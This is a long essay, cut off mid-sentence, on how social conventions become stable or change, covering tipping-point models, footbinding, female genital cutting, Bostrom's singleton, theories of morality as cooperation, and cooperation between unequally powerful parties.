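In a village where everyone goes unarmed, nobody gains by bringing a weapon, and in one where everyone goes armed, a man who leaves his weapon at home loses 3. Both conventions are stable, although every man in the armed village would prefer to live in the unarmed one.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If a share *q* of the men are unarmed, going unarmed yields 5*q* on average, which exceeds the 3 from going armed only when *q* is above 60%. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) gives the general rule that the tipping share equals a lone cooperator's loss among defectors (here 3) divided by the sum of that loss and a lone defector's loss among cooperators (here 2).

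A village's convention therefore depends on its history, which can override even the majority's wishes. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014) simulated a population in which 80% preferred one behaviour, 20% preferred another, and everyone cared more about matching other people than about getting their own way. The minority's preferred behaviour became the norm when about 78% of the population started out with it.

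### Why mistakes favour the safer convention

In the early 1990s the economist Peyton Young asked what happens to conventions in the long run if people sometimes make mistakes or try something different. Suppose ten men go to the market each week. Each makes whichever of two choices would have paid better the week before, and keeps to his habit if both would have paid the same. But one time in ten he does the opposite by mistake.

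The armed village changes only if at least seven men forget their weapons in the same week, which happens about once in 2,100 years. The unarmed village changes if five men bring weapons in the same week, which happens about once in 12 years. In the long run, the village will be armed over 99% of the time, whichever convention it starts with.

Rarer mistakes make both changes less frequent, but the village spends an even larger share of its time armed. Young proved that in games like this one the share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. Economists call the favoured convention stochastically stable. It is the safer one to follow, meaning it has the higher expected payoff for somebody who thinks the others are equally likely to go armed or unarmed. Here, that person's expected payoff is 3 for going armed and 2.5 for going unarmed.

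The better convention can also be the safer one. If two unarmed men gained 7 each instead of 5, unarmed men would average 3.5 against evenly divided neighbours, and mistakes would more often move the group toward peace. Punishment can reverse this. If armed men also took 2 from every unarmed man they met, the tipping share would rise from 43% to 56%, and carrying weapons would again be safer. Punishment therefore holds an established norm in place and also makes a group more likely to drift into that norm by accident.

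In a village of 100, however, 61 men would have to forget their weapons in the same week, which is so unlikely that it would not happen in anyone's lifetime. Young's result is therefore a poor guide to how large societies change within a few centuries, unless people deal mostly with a few neighbours. In that case, a small cluster can switch first and the change can spread from there.

People can make a bad convention more durable by penalising those who leave it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which players' preferences changed gradually, and each player had to weigh the gain from leaving the norm against the loss from differing from the others. A model based on tipping points correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the groups. When players could set the penalty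 for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The players who started a change tended to be more willing than others to take risks, and they tended to dislike conformity more.

*Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) found that players were less likely to replace an unpopular norm when there was a delay between supporting a change and the change taking effect. Requiring more supporters had the same effect. Talking helped players choose a better norm, but not necessarily when they were very unsure whether the norm would ever change.

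### Footbinding and the marriage market

Mackie argues that footbinding was a marriage convention that began at the imperial court about a thousand years ago. In his account, an emperor who kept thousands of women could not be sure who fathered their children, and women who could hardly walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter at court copied the practice, and families below them copied it to marry their daughters into the rank above. By 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the region.

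Mackie's explanation of why footbinding lasted doesn't depend on how it began, for which the evidence is thin. An ordinary husband with one wife had little reason to want her crippled, since she could do less work. By one estimate, a tenth of girls did not survive the binding. But parents believed that no respectable family would accept a daughter-in-law with natural feet, so a family that stopped alone put its daughter's marriage at risk.

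Mackie describes two thresholds for escaping such a trap. The numbers below, for a marriage market of 100 families, are invented to match the general shape of his diagram. Footbinding gives a family a greater advantage when fewer families do it, because a daughter with bound feet stands out more.

| Families that have stopped binding | Payoff to a family that binds | Payoff to a family that has stopped |
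|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 |

If 20 families stop together, they do as well as they did when everyone was binding, and a slightly larger group does better. But the other 80 have no reason to follow until 50 families have stopped. Until then, a family in the group could also gain by quietly going back to binding.

Christian missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it ensured that the daughters would have men to marry. The pledge was public, so a family that broke it damaged its honour. A Chinese society founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members.

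The reformers also explained what binding did to the body and pointed out that people in the rest of the world did not do it. In the example, suppose this lowers the value of binding by 0.7 and raises the value of natural feet by 0.7. The tipping point then falls from 50 families to 15, so if 20 have already pledged, the rest will follow. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion of girls and women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

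The survival of footbinding under the Manchus counts against the argument that competition between groups removes harmful customs. The Manchus opposed the practice and ruled China for more than 250 years, but a Chinese girl's marriage prospects depended on what other Chinese families wanted.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the pledges did much to end footbinding. Hardly any of the people she surveyed remembered hearing propaganda against it. She found that binding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as making cloth at home, and argues that binding declined when cheap factory goods replaced what the girls made. Mackie replies that her findings complement his, since families openly weighed a better marriage against the need for heavy labour. He adds that other changes in Chinese marriage came decades later and much more slowly. But factory goods could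 also have reached a district quickly, so the speed of the collapse doesn't show how much the pledges contributed.

### Female genital cutting

Mackie applies the same account to female genital cutting in parts of Africa. He focuses on infibulation, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Infibulation can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth.

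A 1980 survey of Somali university students illustrates the trap. Of the 70 women, 60% wanted to abolish female genital cutting but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least a quarter of the women held both positions. Among the 40 men, 58% wanted to abolish it and 50% planned it. In a village in northern Sudan, families switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. Some infibulated women there were still unmarried after their younger sisters and cousins, who had the milder operation, had married.

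In a 1996 article, Mackie proposed that African parents try the Chinese pledge. Two years later, he learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had already devised such a pledge without knowing of his article. Nearby villages made pledges of their own. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that organised similar public declarations.

*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea behind those programmes. It began with a simple model in which a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting imposes a loss of *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families have the same practice. A family then does better by cutting only when the proportion of families who cut is above (*b* + *c*)/2*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, this threshold is 70%, so cutting should disappear once just over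 30% of families have given it up.

In this model, that threshold is always above one half, so the better convention is also the safer one, and random mistakes should eventually end cutting. Yet the practice has lasted since at least the second century BC, when a geographer described it on the Red Sea coast. Either random mistakes take an extremely long time to end it, or families who refuse to cut lose more than the model assumes, for example through disgrace.

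The model also predicts that within a group of families that intermarry, either nearly everyone cuts or hardly anyone does. In 2013 Efferson and colleagues checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, using data on about 2,300 girls who were starting school. Parents may not tell the truth about cutting, so the researchers looked for other evidence. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

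In one of the 45 communities, every girl had been cut. The other 44 had cutting rates well between zero and 100%, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that did not. A statistical model in which each community had its own rate fitted far better than one with two types of community. Some of the girls may have been cut later, which would make the rates too low, but that could hardly have turned two distinct clusters into such an even spread.

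Communities might still contain separate marriage markets, one for families who cut and one for families who don't. Efferson and colleagues therefore asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Both answers appeared in every community. Their extended model, which allows for separate markets and for families who don't insist on a shared practice, still predicts cutting rates close to zero or 100%. They also tested how quickly 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

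These results count strongly against the simplest version of Mackie's account, at least in Gezira, where families who cut often live next door to families who do not. Marriage may still matter, since some families in every community said they would insist on a match. A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* suggests, from data on five generations of women, that households differ in how many others must stop before they will. Suppose three households in a community of ten need at most two others to stop first, but each of the rest needs at least five. Then three will stop and seven will continue. Social pressure still influences decisions, but there is no single tipping point, and the community can remain divided.

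The two accounts lead to different advice for anyone trying to end the practice. If Mackie is right, reformers should gather enough families from the same marriage market to change together. They should also judge their progress by people's attitudes, because a campaign can convince nearly everyone before any family stops cutting. If families mostly have their own reasons for cutting, such as religious belief, a public declaration may do little. Vogt, quoted by the University of Zurich, warns that it might only bring together families who were already inclined to stop. Reformers would then have to persuade the others by addressing their own reasons. That is slower, but each family they persuade spares its daughters without waiting for a critical mass.

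The study in Gezira cannot say which approach works better. Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the researchers had not tested any interventions.

### Enforcing a norm that almost nobody wants

The Somali students planned to follow a custom they disliked. People sometimes even press others to follow such a custom. *The Emperor's Dilemma*, by the sociologists Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), attributes this to true believers' contempt for people who conform only to fit in. Those who are pretending fear being found out, and they can look sincere by denouncing someone else. People accused in witch hunts, for example, could save themselves by naming their neighbours.

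Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each of whom could see only eight neighbours. Five believed in a norm and always followed it. The other 995 opposed it, with a firmness that ranged from just above 0 to 0.38. Opponents complied if the share of their neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite, exceeded their firmness. They also began enforcing the norm if the difference exceeded their firmness by more than 0.125, which represented the burden of enforcing it.

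An opponent with three believers among their eight neighbours (a share of 0.375) will start enforcing the norm if their firmness is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of the opponents. Their neighbours then face more pressure, and the norm spreads outwards. Eventually the believers can stop enforcing it, because people who privately reject the norm are enforcing it on one another.

This happened only when the five believers lived close together. If they were scattered, or if everybody could see the whole population, hardly anyone gave in. Adding a few equally stubborn opponents did not prevent the spread, but links between distant neighbourhoods made it less likely. When pretenders could become believers, the norm collapsed, because believers in the simulation stop enforcing once their neighbours comply, whereas pretenders have to keep enforcing to prove themselves.

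Outside simulations, it is hard to tell people who pretend to support a norm from those who believe in it, as Centola and colleagues admit. The evidence that people misjudge what others think is better. In the late 1960s, for example, white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. If people are merely silent, one person who speaks up may be enough to end the pretence, as the child does in Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. But if they also enforce the norm, they may punish the first person to speak up, even though they privately agree.

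Public agreement is therefore weak evidence that a norm has any real support. It is even weaker when people no longer know of an alternative. Mackie notes that women who had all undergone infibulation as girls accepted its effects as normal. Women in Sudan told an interviewer that their urination was normal, and then explained that it took about 15 minutes.

### A world without rival groups

Neighbours of a group trapped in a bad norm can conquer the group, outgrow it, take in people who leave it, or show its members that another way of living is possible. Chinese reformers made good use of foreign examples. If the whole world came under one authority, this outside pressure would end, and a bad norm could become locked in.

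Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that everyone enforces. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that a singleton may be the only way to stop competition from eroding values.

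Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy their minds into computers. In one scenario, these copies save effort by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is rich and intricate but nobody in it is conscious. In another, the copies remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those who spend time on friendship, music or jokes lose ground to those who don't. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he argues that people have no good reason to assume that competition won't lead to them.

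If competition did lead that way, preventing such competitors from appearing would not be enough. Some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and stopping every new variety would require a society in which nothing could change. Bostrom prefers to change which ways of living succeed, for example by taxing the most ruthless and subsidising the worthwhile ones. But, like Alexander, he thinks rivals would outcompete any single country that tried this, so only an authority without rivals could keep it up.

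The three groups from the earlier example show how this could work. The humane group grew by 2% per generation and the harsh group by 5%, so after 100 generations the humane group had about 5% of the population. If a world authority imposed a tax that cut the harsh group's growth to 1%, the humane group would instead have about 72% after 100 generations. The authority could just as easily tax the humane group, which would then disappear even faster than under free competition.

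Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk "that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent." In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he adds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

A singleton could also arise without anyone planning it. Bostrom considers a long struggle among shifting alliances whose members can bind themselves permanently, perhaps because technology lets them inspect and control one another's motives. Humane people might survive the struggle if they had made a deal with the winning side. Cooperation would then have decided the outcome, but the surviving values would be those of the winning coalition's members.

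An established singleton might still change from within. Its rulers could reconsider, or its subjects could organise as the opponents of footbinding did. Bostrom suggests that it could interfere very little in people's lives and leave room for experiments. But he also says that, to be secure, it would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. This would stop later rulers from abandoning the weak if the constitution protected them, but it would also stop movements for reform if it did not.

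## Whether morality is a set of rules for cooperation

A permanent constitution would be less frightening if the rules that hold a society together were mostly moral rules. Some researchers think this is so because they take morality to be a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. If they are right, competition that rewards cooperation also rewards morality, and a group that works well together is already close to being a decent one.

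### Seven kinds of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, a researcher at Oxford, calls his version of this idea morality-as-cooperation. It draws on the theory of non-zero-sum games, which are situations where everyone can gain or at least avoid a loss. Examples include two people lifting a log together and two rivals who could settle a dispute without a fight. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, list seven solutions to problems of this kind and predict that people everywhere will consider all seven morally good.

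| Problem | Solution | Societies where the study found approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can spread one's own | Helping family | 47 |
| People gain by acting together but have to agree on how | Loyalty to the group | 44 |
| Someone may accept a favour and never return it | Returning favours, and taking revenge | 43 |
| A fight would hurt both rivals | Bravery, which shows who is stronger | 32 |
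| A fight would hurt both rivals | Deference to superiors | 35 |
| Two people want something they could divide | Fair division | 9 |
| Two people want something one of them already has | Respect for property | 54 |

Some of these solutions depend on power. Deference counts as cooperation because both rivals avoid injury if the weaker one gives way, though the weaker one still doesn't get the resource. In the game theory that Curry and his co-authors use, one way to settle a dispute is to divide the resource in proportion to bargaining power. Two people with equal power would split 100 units evenly, but someone with three times the other's power would get 75.

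To test their prediction, Curry and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies, anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live, for material on ethics, norms and related subjects. They found 3,460 paragraphs on 60 societies from six regions of the world, ranging from the Mbuti foragers of central Africa to Koreans. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked those that presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Agreement between coders was moderate overall (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poor for fair division (0.14). The three settled their differences by discussion.

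Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other passages from Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

This is good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit. Curry goes further in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*: "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." But the study recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly they approved or which value took priority when two conflicted. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse. The coding rules were also lenient, counting a bare mention of "property rights" as approval.

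The study provides even less evidence about whom the norms protected. Siding with one's group in a dispute counted as helping the group, and not stealing "from your group at least" counted as respecting property, so a society that raided outsiders but never robbed its own members could have scored well. The coders also found plenty of praise for sharing and generosity. They left it out unless the sharing settled a dispute, because they often could not tell whether people meant generosity to relatives, friends or everyone.

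### What else people call good

The study found that people everywhere call cooperation good, but it could not show whether everything they call good is cooperation, because the coders looked only for the seven behaviours. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people also care about what happens to the bodies of the dead, condemn various kinds of sex, and think it wrong to walk up to a stranger and punch them. Two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, add the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides may want.

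Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may turn out to concern cooperation. Rules about corpses can prevent disease, and rules about sex can protect marriages. They argue that harm has no fixed moral value, and that people condemn it when it is uncooperative, approve of it as punishment, and treat it as neutral in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, including some conflicts between groups. They suggest that the theory could even explain honour killings as punishment for defying the elders who arrange marriages.

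They explain these attitudes without defending them. But a theory on which morality may require killing a runaway daughter gives little support to the hope that cooperation brings humane values with it. The more of people's actual moral codes the theory explains, the less reason there is to think that being moral, in the theory's sense, means being humane.

The philosopher David Wong asks how the theory can accommodate autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. Curry and his co-authors answer that a fulfilling life may well require freedom, including freedom from other people's cooperative schemes, but that only cooperative goals are moral ones. Humane values give weight to people's freedom for its own sake, so under the theory, part of what makes values humane lies outside morality.

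### Moral beliefs as maps

Curry's study describes what people call good. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, the philosophers Sterelny and Fraser (2017) ask what would make such beliefs true. They argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. A moral rule is true if it belongs to a set of norms that would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough for the cooperation to last. Everyone in a society could be mistaken about which rules those are, just as they could be mistaken about which foods are poisonous.

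Sterelny and Fraser argue that moral beliefs help people live together partly because some of them are true, though they come mixed with superstition and prejudice. They say moral beliefs are more like ancient astronomy than like beliefs about witches. People who thought the sun went round the earth could still use the sky to navigate, tell the time and follow the seasons, because many of their everyday beliefs about it were accurate. Beliefs about witches gave no useful guidance, since burning witches did nothing to save the crops.

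People can find better norms by noticing how their behaviour makes others feel, at least when they care about those others, and, in mixed societies, by seeing how neighbours with different norms fare. Cultural group selection may spread the better norms too. People also have a personal reason to get morality right, because they want to choose fair and trustworthy partners and want such partners to choose them.

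Sterelny and Fraser do not claim that this works reliably. People also have to fit in with their neighbours, so a man living where custom forbids talking to women has reason to obey the custom and even believe in it. Elites also influence moral opinion in their own favour. Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs may have followed the facts about cooperation more closely among early foragers than in the first states, which were much more unequal.

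Sterelny and Fraser's standard requires more of a norm than stability, but it may not always select one norm. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution*, imagine two rivers on which families upstream can divert the water. Families downstream bring gifts to those upstream on one river and threaten them on the other. Both customs keep the water flowing, and children on both rivers learn the custom as a duty without learning what it was for. Sterelny and Fraser could prefer the gifts if threats led to costly fights. If both customs worked equally well, the facts about cooperation would not favour either.

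Cruelty raises a similar difficulty. Sterelny and Fraser think the rule against it is true and that people have come to accept it partly because it is true. They also conjecture that people would respond to cruelty differently if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment. Someone with humane values might reluctantly accept such punishment in that world, but would still count the victim's pain against it.

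### A slaveholding society

A society whose free members cooperate well and live off slave labour is a hard case for both theories. Isufi, Poje and colleagues (2022), in *Prismal view of ethics*, observe that slave-owning societies from Greece to South America had rules of respect and cooperation among equals. They differed from other societies in which people they counted as equals.

The free members of a slaveholding society can practise all seven of Curry's virtues. They look after their families, fight bravely for their city, repay their debts, obey their magistrates and divide the spoils of war fairly. They also respect one another's property, which includes slaves. By these standards, returning a runaway slave is honest, and running away defies a superior and deprives an owner of property. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies differed in who could own what, including "each other",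 but did not code these differences.

Sterelny and Fraser have a better answer. They say that true moral principles support stable cooperation because they are "fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive" to keep cooperating. Whether slavery passes this test depends on what it is compared with. Slaves would do better in a society that had never enslaved them, so they have no incentive to support slavery over freedom. But once their owners threaten to whip or kill them for refusing to work, they do have an incentive to work. Sterelny and Fraser clearly mean mutual benefit, so slavery fails their test. Selection, however, can preserve an arrangement in which people cooperate only to avoid punishment.

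Defenders of morality-as-cooperation can reply that a society without slaves would be more cooperative. In a footnote, Curry and colleagues say that people will consider cooperation bad only when it undermines a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank. Slavery could be wrong for the same reason, since the masters' cooperation with one another undermines a wider cooperation that would include the slaves.

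This reply needs a way to measure which cooperation is larger. Counting participants doesn't work, because slaves already take part in production. Suppose a society has 70 free members and 30 slaves. A free person needs 2 units of food to live, and the masters give each slave only 1. If the society freed its slaves and shared its product equally, it would produce slightly more.

| | With slavery | After abolition |
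|---|---|---|
| Each of the 70 free members receives | 5 | 4 |
| Each of the other 30 people receives | 1 | 4 |
| Total product | 380 | 400 |
| Left over for war once everyone has eaten | 210 | 200 |

Abolition is the larger cooperation if each person's gains and losses count equally, because the slaves gain 90 units in total and the masters lose 70. But abolition is against the masters' own interests, since each loses 1 unit. The argument could persuade them only if they already counted a slave's gains equally with a master's, which is itself a humane judgement.

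Selection favours abolition if societies win by producing more. It favours slavery if they win by having more to spend on war, because slaves eat less than free people and so leave more for war. Small changes can reverse this result too. If the masters had to spend 15 units on guards, they would have only 195 left for war. The Union, where most labour was free, defeated the Confederacy, which depended on slaves. But Rome conquered the Mediterranean with an enormous slave population, although many of its rivals also held slaves.

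Reflection could favour abolition even where competition did not. A master might notice that nothing about the slaves justifies treating them differently, or that any free person captured in war could end up in their place. Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways of finding better norms, but these may not lead a master to such thoughts. Masters may see their slaves suffer, but they learn little from it if they don't already care about them. They may compare their lives with those of people in free societies, but they will probably look at how people like themselves are doing. Slaves can seldom choose whom they work for, so a master who treats them badly rarely loses them to a fairer one.

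The philosopher Michael Huemer gives reflection a much larger role. According to Cofnas, Huemer defines liberalism as recognising people's moral equality, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion. He argues that natural selection and culture cannot explain why societies have drifted towards liberalism after a long history of illiberal views, and he takes the drift as evidence that liberalism is true. But growing wealth and security could also have made people more willing to care about outsiders, without selection for such concern or special insight into moral truth.

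### A morality that adjusts to danger

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell develop an explanation of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They call a morality exclusive if it largely confines concern to the group, and inclusive if it extends concern further. In its fullest form, inclusive morality protects people because they are people, or animals because they can suffer, whether or not they are useful as partners. Sauer points out in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle* (2019) that a morality that protected only useful partners would leave out infants, severely disabled people and future generations. Buchanan and Powell argue that the standard evolutionary account cannot explain such wide concern.

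Their opponents are "evoconservatives", who think that evolution left people too tribal for morality to become much more inclusive. Buchanan and Powell reply with the example of the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea does better without it when no predators are near.

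Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality develops in a similar way. People become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with signs that outsiders bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. But hostility also deprives people of opportunities to trade, marry and form alliances with other groups, so they can become more inclusive where there are few signs of danger. Because the change is a matter of degree, Buchanan and Powell say a dial may be a better comparison than a switch. Unlike fleas, humans also learn about danger from what others tell them, which may be false.

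Low danger makes inclusive morality possible but does not guarantee it. Buchanan and Powell think that early friendliness towards outsiders probably came from self-interest rather than concern for them. They also think that favouring one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to others does. Evolution may therefore have given people the flexibility to deal peacefully with strangers, while inclusive morality also required institutions, moral reasoning and practice in seeing other people's point of view.

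### The evidence for the dial

Buchanan and Powell cite Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill's finding that people are more ethnocentric and suspicious of foreigners in places with more infectious disease. They also cite studies finding that threats from another group make people more fearful, angry or disgusted towards it. And they point out that some early humans traded over long distances, which would have been difficult if those humans had treated every stranger as an enemy.

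The correlation with disease does not show that disease is the cause. Places with a lot of infection also tend to be poor and to have weak governments, and either could make people rely on their own group. Romano and colleagues' experiment in 42 countries also fits the theory poorly, since people favoured compatriots no less where the rule of law was stronger. But the experiment measured generosity, which Buchanan and Powell expect to vary less than hostility.

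The ultimatum game provides further evidence. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has decided beforehand which offers to accept. If the stranger has ruled out the actual offer, both get nothing. Henrich and co-authors found that people in societies with well-developed markets tended to treat strangers more fairly than people in societies without them. Buchanan and Powell take this as a sign that regular, profitable dealings with strangers make people more inclusive.

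Fairness might instead have helped markets to grow. The game also involves a stranger who can reject an unfair offer, a power slaves did not have. The Atlantic slave trade operated through markets with credit, insurance and contracts between strangers, so markets can widen cooperation among traders who treat other people as goods.

Buchanan and Powell also compare humans' two closest relatives. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, often raid and kill members of other groups. Bonobos, whose food is plentiful, are fairly peaceful toward other groups. Bonobos also have smaller teeth, shorter faces and other features typical of domesticated animals, which suggests that they evolved to be less aggressive after separating from chimpanzees. The comparison supports a link between plenty and peace through inherited change over many generations, but it does not show that an individual's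 morality adjusts to the conditions of childhood.

There is fairly good evidence that danger encourages hostility to outsiders. The evidence that safety leads people to value outsiders for their own sake is weaker, because most of it concerns peaceful or fair dealings that can benefit both sides.

### Is inclusive morality a luxury?

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Sauer objects that this concedes too much to the evoconservatives. Poor and violent societies need inclusive morality most, but on Buchanan and Powell's account they are the least able to develop it. For example, large, prosperous cities may foster liberal attitudes, but people have to overcome much conflict before they can build such cities.

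Sauer would rather rely on institutions that make people's sympathies matter less. Well-designed rules can protect a minority even if the majority never cares about it. He adds that people often mistreat others because they find them disgusting, not because they lack empathy, and that reducing disgust may be easier than extending sympathy to everyone. People can also direct their group loyalty toward something harmless, such as Manchester United or Liverpool.

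This is a useful correction, and Buchanan and Powell could accept much of it. A police force that protects everyone, or a clean water supply, can reduce danger before anyone's attitudes change, and the attitudes may follow. But somebody has to create and maintain these institutions, and in a slaveholding society the masters have the power to do so. Institutions can make up for a lack of sympathy only if those who control them have some other reason to protect the weak.

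### If humane values depend on safety

If Buchanan and Powell are right, the reply to Alexander is partly backwards. War and scarcity may reward cooperation within groups, but they also produce signs of danger that make people less humane towards outsiders. The conditions that favour parochial altruism would then be the worst for inclusive morality. Humane values, like art and leisure, would depend on spare resources, and would be among the things Alexander expects competition to remove.

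Competition may still promote humane values indirectly, because a group that defeats its rivals, or grows rich by trading with them, may become safe enough to treat people better. Rome and Hawaii, whose rulers abolished human sacrifice only after they had won their wars, would fit this pattern. In such cases, humane treatment follows success and so cannot explain it. A secure group could keep its humane values as long as something else, such as wealth or good generals, kept it secure. Competition for customers may also be much less damaging than competition for territory, because it gives people reasons to deal with strangers.

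Humane values would also be vulnerable to fear. Buchanan and Powell argue that societies can lose their gains in inclusiveness if harsh conditions return, or if enough people merely believe they have. Leaders who benefit from fear have a reason to spread that belief. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, because two groups that arm themselves against imagined threats from each other become dangerous to each other.

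The same flexibility offers some hope. If danger changes people's morality without destroying their capacity for a wider one, a society that becomes cruel during a long war can become humane again once it is safe. But the recovery may be slow. Buchanan and Powell cite the honour culture of the American South, which some researchers trace to settlers from lawless herding regions, where a man had to answer theft with violence to protect his animals. That culture lasted well into the twentieth century, long after police and courts had taken over that job.

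## What cooperation offers those without power

A society that no longer fears anyone can safely treat the weak well, but it can also mistreat them without consequences. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined the extreme case of a species living among humans that could reason but was too weak in body and mind to resist, and "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment".

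Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would require people to be gentle with rational creatures too weak to resist them. But people would owe the creatures no justice, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted. In his view, rules about property and promises exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. Masters who could take whatever they liked would gain nothing by keeping these rules, so only compassion would restrain them. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures could still obey, give up their possessions and resent their position.

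Hume wrote that humans are plainly in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to think they were in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. But Native Americans could and often did resist. People may therefore lose the protection of justice even when others only believe they are helpless.

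Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, and Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, both reject reading the passage as permission to exploit the weak. Sugden argues that for Hume a duty of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children, is as strict as a duty of justice, such as the duty to repay a debt. Self-interest gives people a reason to establish justice among equals, but gentleness towards the helpless has to come from sympathy.

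### When the stronger side does better alone

The repeated prisoner's dilemma formalizes Hume's point. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives one of four possible payoffs.

- *T* goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- *R* goes to each player if both cooperate.
- *P* goes to each player if both defect.
- *S* goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

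Suppose these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, but players who keep meeting can use a strategy called grim trigger. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) defines this as cooperating as long as both players have always cooperated, and defecting otherwise.

Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats it as the probability that the dealings will continue. A player who always cooperates averages *R* per round. One who defects gets *T* once and *P* from then on, for a weighted average of (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*. Cooperation therefore lasts if

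δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so two entirely selfish players can cooperate if they have at least an even chance of meeting again. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025) gives the same example.

Now suppose one side is stronger and can get more than 1 without any agreement, perhaps by force.

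| What the stronger side gets without agreement (*P*) | Weight on the future it needs in order to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

The weight on future rounds cannot reach 2. The stronger side gets 4 on its own, so it has no reason to accept 3 and, strictly speaking, is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Patience makes no difference, because a longer future only adds rounds in which the stronger side would be better off without the agreement.

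The two sides might still agree on unequal terms. If the weaker side gets 1 without an agreement, they have 5 between them when they fight and 6 when they cooperate. If they agree that the stronger side gets 4.5 and the weaker 1.5, the stronger side's threshold is (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 4), which is 0.5 again. If the weaker side can still get 5 by cheating, it has more to gain that way, and its threshold is 0.875. Cooperation can therefore survive a large difference in power, but the stronger side gets most of the total. If the weaker side added nothing to the total, the stronger would have no selfish reason to accept any terms.

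### How much inequality reciprocity can bear

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied the same problem in a public goods game where players have different incomes. Take two players, and suppose that the experimenter multiplies whatever they put into the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who puts in 1 unit gets 0.8 back and gives the other player 0.8. The richer player therefore loses 0.2 on each unit of their own income and gains 0.8 on each unit of the poorer player's. If both are to go on giving everything, the richer player needs

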